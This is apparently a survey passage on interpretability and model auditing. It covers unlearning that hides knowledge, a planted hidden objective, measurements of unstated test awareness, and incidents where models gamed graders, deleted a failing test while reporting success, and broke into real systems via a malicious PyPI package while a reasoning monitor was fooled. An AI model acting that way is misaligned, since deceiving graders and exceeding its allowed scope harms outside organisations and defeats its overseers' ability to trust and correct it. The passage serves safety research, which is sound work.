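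*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) separates the original study's results into some measured over thousands of trials and others that rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. In one of the better-measured results, Astra repaired a network that drives a simulated car. The car used to stall at a ramp, but after Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights, it succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Kundu got similar results with Claude, which raised one failing controller's success rate from 0% to 100% and another's from 0% to 85.6%. However, every network Claude repaired ended up carrying out a solution found in textbooks, so Claude may have written that solution over the old network without working out what was wrong with it.

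### Turning weight changes into steering vectors

Fine-tuning usually controls behaviour more reliably than steering, and researchers can combine separate fine-tuning runs by adding their weight changes together. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) tried to give steering vectors the same advantages.

They first fine-tuned a model separately for each behaviour with LoRA, the method that trains small added matrices. They then multiplied each behaviour's weight change by an adjustable strength, s, and calculated how fast the state h at one layer changes as each strength rises from zero:

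h(s₁, s₂, …) ≈ h(0) + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is the derivative of h with respect to sᵢ at zero, averaged over many prompts. Each vᵢ then serves as an ordinary steering vector.

Averaging loses the weight edit's dependence on the input, as the small matrix example shows. At full strength, the rank-one edit adds (2, 0) to the output for (1, 2), (0.4, 0) for (1, 0) and nothing for (2, −1). If these three inputs were the whole sample, the steering vector would be the average of the three additions, (0.8, 0). Adding it moves the output for the edited key, (1, 2), less than halfway to its target and changes the output for (2, −1), which the weight edit left alone. A real network has a further error, because its state doesn't change at a constant rate as the edit's strength rises. Kunda and colleagues prove that the second derivatives limit this error, and they train correction matrices partly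 to keep those derivatives small.

The test used three styles that a model can adopt in any combination: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Classifiers measured how often each requested style appeared.

| Model | New method | Best other steering method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 31.3% |
| Average of the three | 46.4% | 30.3% |

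The large average lead comes almost entirely from Qwen. On Gemma, analogies appeared in only 0.5% of the replies that should have contained them. Adding the weight changes directly to the models produced the requested styles 79.9% of the time on average, but this changed every layer, while the steering vectors acted on one. The method also requires fine-tuning a model for each behaviour, so it suits people who already have the weight changes and want to switch them on and off.

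*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a way to change a model's behaviour by editing its weights. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour, such as flattery, and another towards the opposite, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other. This cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples, much as subtracting averages does for activations. Adding the difference to the original model's weights often changed behaviour in a wider range of situations than activation steering did. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that these differences can be used to detect a worrying trait emerging during training, without having to find an input that triggers it.

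### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Someone with both versions of a model can expose a rank-one edit almost completely by subtracting one set of weights from the other. In the small example, the difference has rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0). The non-zero row is a multiple of the edited key, (1, 2), so an investigator could look for texts that produce that key. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, and a list of those changes is hard to interpret.

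Matching up the neurons makes the differences easier to interpret. Shone and Dunlap applied their neuron-by-neuron comparison to three kinds of deliberately flawed model. The first had a planted trigger for bad behaviour. The second showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. The third showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Descriptions of the original model's neurons should therefore still mostly apply, so an auditor would only need to investigate how the use of those neurons has changed.

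### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

"Unlearning" methods try to remove dangerous knowledge, private data or copyrighted text from a model by training it further, rather than training it again from scratch. Most evaluations check whether the model can still answer questions about the subject, but a model that gives wrong answers may still contain the information. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models appeared to have forgotten on standard tests, but not when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

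In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found evidence that unlearning can hide facts in a model without removing them. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly lost, then tested them on other lost facts that nobody could infer from those. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining couldn't have supplied the tested facts, so they must have still been in the weights.

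In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that had undergone unlearning to remove hacking knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead. A Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Some of the models scored close to 25% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

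Neuron activity shows that the methods hide the knowledge in two ways. With some methods, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, cybersecurity text disrupts the model's computation, much as a planted trigger would. With others, the model seems to reach the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the output, partly because neurons that are active on all text become several times more active.

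Interventions support this account. In some models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some of the suppressed answers to first place. For two methods, the researchers removed the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations, and the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so they must have come from elsewhere in the model.

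Hiding knowledge still makes it harder for ordinary users to reach, which may be enough for a company that controls access to its model. Hiding it gives much less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain the model or reverse the edit.

A probe can also miss hidden knowledge. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested several internal measures on models built so that the researchers knew whether a fact was present, absent or suppressed. One common unlearning method, NPO, trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Another, RMU, pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction. After NPO on both models tested, and after RMU on one of them, linear probes found no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never learned them. Yet the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than that model learned them. Relearning speed is therefore the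 more convincing test, but it requires a comparison model that has never learned the facts, and training one from scratch is too expensive in most real cases.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that needs neither retraining nor an attack. They give a model a question about a subject and the same question with the identifying names removed, then subtract the second activation from the first. If the model contains knowledge of the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across many questions; otherwise they should scatter. To measure the scatter, they average the differences in batches, scale each average to length 1, and take the mean squared distance between these averages, which is 0 for identical directions and 2 for perpendicular ones.

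The measure cleanly separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors in all ten models tested. But these are extreme cases, and the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model knows the answers. After unlearning, more scatter was associated with less success at recovering the knowledge by putting examples in the prompt, but the correlation was only −0.51. For other kinds of attack, other measures were better predictors, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. A developer couldn't rely on a low-risk result from this measure alone to decide whether a model is safe to release.

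## Using these methods together to investigate a model

To decide whether to release a model, developers question it, read its written reasoning, apply probes and verbalizers, steer it, and search its training data. It is hard to tell how well such an investigation works, because nobody has a list of a real model's faults to check the results against.

### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training the fault into a model themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they created the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits the 52 reward-model biases listed in an invented Oxford study. They trained it to act on only 47 of the biases, but it also acted on the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models in addition to the 47 specific behaviours.

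Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange text with the model, and failed. Access to internals may not fully explain the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. Someone who found a suspicious entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could look up the training texts that activated it, and some of those texts described the biases outright.

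Later experiments separated the two advantages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests, a dictionary trained on ordinary text had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models.

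An auditor with access to the training data still has to search the right part of it. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the early documents. The agents with full access tended to assume that the problem began in later training, so they searched there first.

The 2025 game is therefore better evidence for the value of training data than of internals. Agents that had a verbalizer but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, which is a fairer estimate of what internals add. Even that estimate may be too high for naturally occurring faults, since there might be no training documents that describe them explicitly.

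### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

A difficulty with real models, which the game didn't have, is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would elsewhere. It may also recognise the test without mentioning this in its output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.6's unstated awareness of being tested by having a verbalizer describe the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if a grading model classified any of the 50 descriptions as referring to a test. Two researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand, and the grading model's labels matched theirs 97% of the time.

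As a control, the researchers applied the measure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as the approximate noise level. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they tried, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. Some of the descriptions named that benchmark, but a model can recognise a familiar format without suspecting that anyone is examining its conduct.

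Because one description in 50 is enough for a transcript to count as aware, rare mistakes have a large effect. If the verbalizer or the grader wrongly reported a reference to testing at one token in 1,000, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. At one token in 100, about 40% would. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model stated openly, because the random tokens rarely fell on the short passages where the model mentioned a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations.

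The team had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just analysed a sample. As expected, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Anthropic used a different measure in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The researchers ran automated audits, in which another AI played the user in various risky situations, and removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. The verbalizer described a single token per turn, the colon that introduces the model's reply. Of these turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model usually left unstated.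 Of about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions, only seven showed unstated awareness and none showed stated awareness. Anthropic warns that false signs of awareness might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused because of the danger of nuclear proliferation and never questioned whether the request was real. The verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation. But almost any reader would find this scenario contrived, so the verbalizer may have recovered the gist of the conversation from the activation and drawn that conclusion itself.

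Anthropic also built a probe for awareness of being tested, using the difference in average activations between prompts that describe a situation as a test and matched prompts that don't. Its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, so at least one of the two methods must be measuring awareness poorly. Anthropic has more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested can also mislead. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, and less to a change in how the model reasons about tests. Anthropic again reported significant awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words.

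Written reasoning may become an even less reliable guide to what a model is thinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can solve a hard problem this way could presumably also recognize that it is being tested without writing that down.

### Suppressing the recognition

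Researchers can steer against a model's awareness that it is in a test, which they can't remove by asking the model to forget. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes an early version of this experiment, and the company repeated it on Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview.

For Mythos Preview, the researchers made three vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. The pairs for the first vector differed in whether an agent recognises a test, those for the second in whether somebody monitors the outputs, and those for the third in whether an agent changes its behaviour under observation. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation. Stronger steering began to garble the text.

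Steering can change behaviour simply by disturbing the model. As a control, the team made more vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", and steered with them at the same strength.

Suppressing awareness made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted help causing harm increased the most. Obedience to harmful instructions from operators and deception of users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppression had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. The control vectors had modest or statistically insignificant effects. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

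The obvious reading is that some of the model's good behaviour in audits depended on recognising them, so ordinary audits make it look slightly safer than it is. The largest effect could have another explanation. The model may represent suspicion that a conversation is staged in much the same way as suspicion of the user, so subtracting the vector could make it more trusting in general, including towards real criminals. The train sentences don't test for this because they have nothing to do with trust. A vector for suspicion of the user, unrelated to testing, would be a more informative control.

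### Thinking about the grader

During training, a model may also work out how to satisfy whatever is grading it. Anthropic describes a task in which Mythos Preview had to avoid macros, which are small built-in programs. The model used them anyway and set an unused variable, "No_macro_used", to "True". Its text never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer described the variable as a signal to "potential checkers".

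In a second case, the model broke a test that had been passing, deleted the file containing it, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of tokens. A sparse autoencoder showed an entry for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, which Anthropic attributes to gaps in the dictionary. The researchers didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected the model's behavior in either case.

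Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test this for Opus 4.6, in a much simpler situation. A user asked for a random odd number, while the operator's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's description of one token in the instructions, changed "reward" to "penalty" so that it described a penalty for even numbers, and turned the edit into a steering vector. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. Because the edit changed only that word, it couldn't have worked by making the model more likely to output some particular number.

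### What Claude believed during the break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had acted under a "false belief" about their surroundings. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have relied solely on Claude's stated beliefs.

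The most serious case involved Mythos 5, whose task was to steal a secret from a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation.

Anthropic's investigators examined this run by showing pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, interrupting the run with questions, and changing part of the transcript before letting the model continue. They also used verbalizers and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text.

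| Test of Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Fresh copies judge each piece of evidence on its own | 79% called real, against about 1% in the original reasoning |
| Ask whether its actions could do real harm | "Yes" 13% of the time, or 27% if told that the answer is private |
| Add signs that the internet is real, just before it commits to the upload | Says the target may be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but goes ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
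| State outright that the host is on the public internet | Never continues with the original upload |
| Remind it which systems are in scope | Stops 90% of the time after an immediate reminder, 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Verbalizer, on actions where the reasoning mentions a simulation | Describes the surroundings as real in 44 of 234 |
| Template lens, on sentences that call the surroundings simulated | Signs of words like "probably" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |

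Only the last two rows required access to activations. The other tests provide most of the case against July's explanation. They show that the model could recognise evidence of a real network, that it mostly failed to do so once it had a plan, and that acknowledging the possibility of harm didn't stop it.

The results from internals are suggestive at best. For example, the verbalizer described a "real Stripe Checkout page" where the model's reasoning called the payment page simulated. The verbalizer might have detected a belief the model hadn't stated, or it might have described a page that looked genuine. The investigators also used the verbalizer on answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers, the verbalizer repeatedly described the model as making excuses. Anthropic points out that this could also have an innocent explanation, because the model was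 writing an argument for continuing.

A second model, used only for research inside Anthropic, spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, wrongly decided that the connection was a replica, and attacked outside systems. When investigators asked what it would do if its target were certainly real, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it wouldn't proceed, but continued anyway in 210 of those. The verbalizer repeatedly described excuses in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that second group consisted of only the 15 remaining answers, a rate of 10 in 210 would predict fewer than one case, so finding none would be weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

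There was little doubt about what a third model, Claude Opus 4.7, believed. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 and the research model had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing their tasks. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and called the results from the model's internals "inconclusive on their own". The assessment therefore showed that the model's stated belief was poorly supported, but not whether the model internally represented the truth while its output contradicted that truth.

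The investigation also showed why a better reading of internals would be useful. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads written reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. Text can also mislead investigators when agents alter it. In the Hugging Face breach, agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, as Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations.

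### From single findings to a risk rating

Anthropic's own tests before release hadn't revealed that Mythos 5 could misbehave this badly. The system card did report that the model's internals showed it was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive, but a developer can't tell from this how far the model would go.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and sets out its reasoning most formally for misalignment. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy of an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, to review.

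Evidence from internals can only weakly support a low rating. The methods found unstated awareness, excuses and thoughts about graders in particular transcripts, often with some independent support. Ruling out misalignment would require knowing how often the methods miss such things, and in the blackmail test the verbalizer missed awareness that the model had stated explicitly.

### Disagreement about what the field should aim for

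For years, many researchers hoped to solve this problem by understanding networks completely. They would break a model into parts, describe how the parts interact, and check the description for anything dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Neel Nanda replied to such hopes soon afterwards in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that no current approach, whether it uses a model's internals or only its text, is likely to show with high confidence that a powerful model isn't deceptive. An explanation of a network always leaves something out, and that could include the deception. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He still thinks interpretability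 is useful, and *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* includes his view that it has already helped with safety and could do more if researchers gave up on complete understanding.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They recommend choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new methods only when those fail.

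In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team explains how this could help with deception. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, investigators need to know whether it did so deliberately or by mistake, because the right responses are very different. They can look for evidence about that one action without proving that the model is safe everywhere. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but poor at giving a complete picture, so they prefer tasks that don't require one.

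A method that often fails can still improve safety if it fails on different cases from other methods. Suppose reading a model's text catches 80% of deceptive actions and a probe catches 50%. Together they catch 90% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% if the probe catches only actions that the text already reveals. So a probe's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy on cases where the text looks innocent. Researchers also have the fewest labelled examples of these cases.

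The pragmatic approach has critics on two sides. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that scientists can rarely predict what a great discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. The neuron studies of late 2026 lend this objection some support, because they began with basic questions about what networks are made of and produced tools that auditors can use. But the historical argument relies only on successes, and it is little evidence about whether researchers can completely understand a large model in time to help.

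*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different complaint about research on internals whose only goal is to do well on practical tasks. Such research takes more resources than the text-only methods it has to compete with, and the work that survives this competition may do little to increase understanding. The essay says that verbalizers fail on both practical performance and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be invented.

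The investigation of Mythos 5 partly supports this complaint, since changing the transcript and rerunning the model was more informative than the verbalizer. Suppressing evaluation awareness better supports the pragmatic approach. Developers can write more realistic tests, but a capable enough model may still recognise them as tests. Methods that use only text cannot remove that recognition without changing the test.

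Long tasks are a problem for everyone in this dispute. Google DeepMind's team says that with most methods, researchers implicitly study a single pass through the network, which produces one token. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and each token the model wrote affected what it did afterwards. Google DeepMind's team doesn't know how to reduce such a run to a few important passes without losing something that matters.

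On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities. The team had mainly pursued the complete programme of finding a network's parts and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey cites the recent incidents and the declining usefulness of written reasoning as reasons for the change, and notes that OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

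The two companies' programmes are now much closer than they were in 2024, and both would benefit from using internals during training as well as afterwards. Google DeepMind's team describes methods that remove an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model learns a different solution. The team cautions that enough training pressure will defeat any such method. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that if developers rewarded a model for activations that verbalizers describe as harmless, the model could learn to produce those activations while continuing to misbehave. Auditors would then lose a method they now use to catch misbehaviour.
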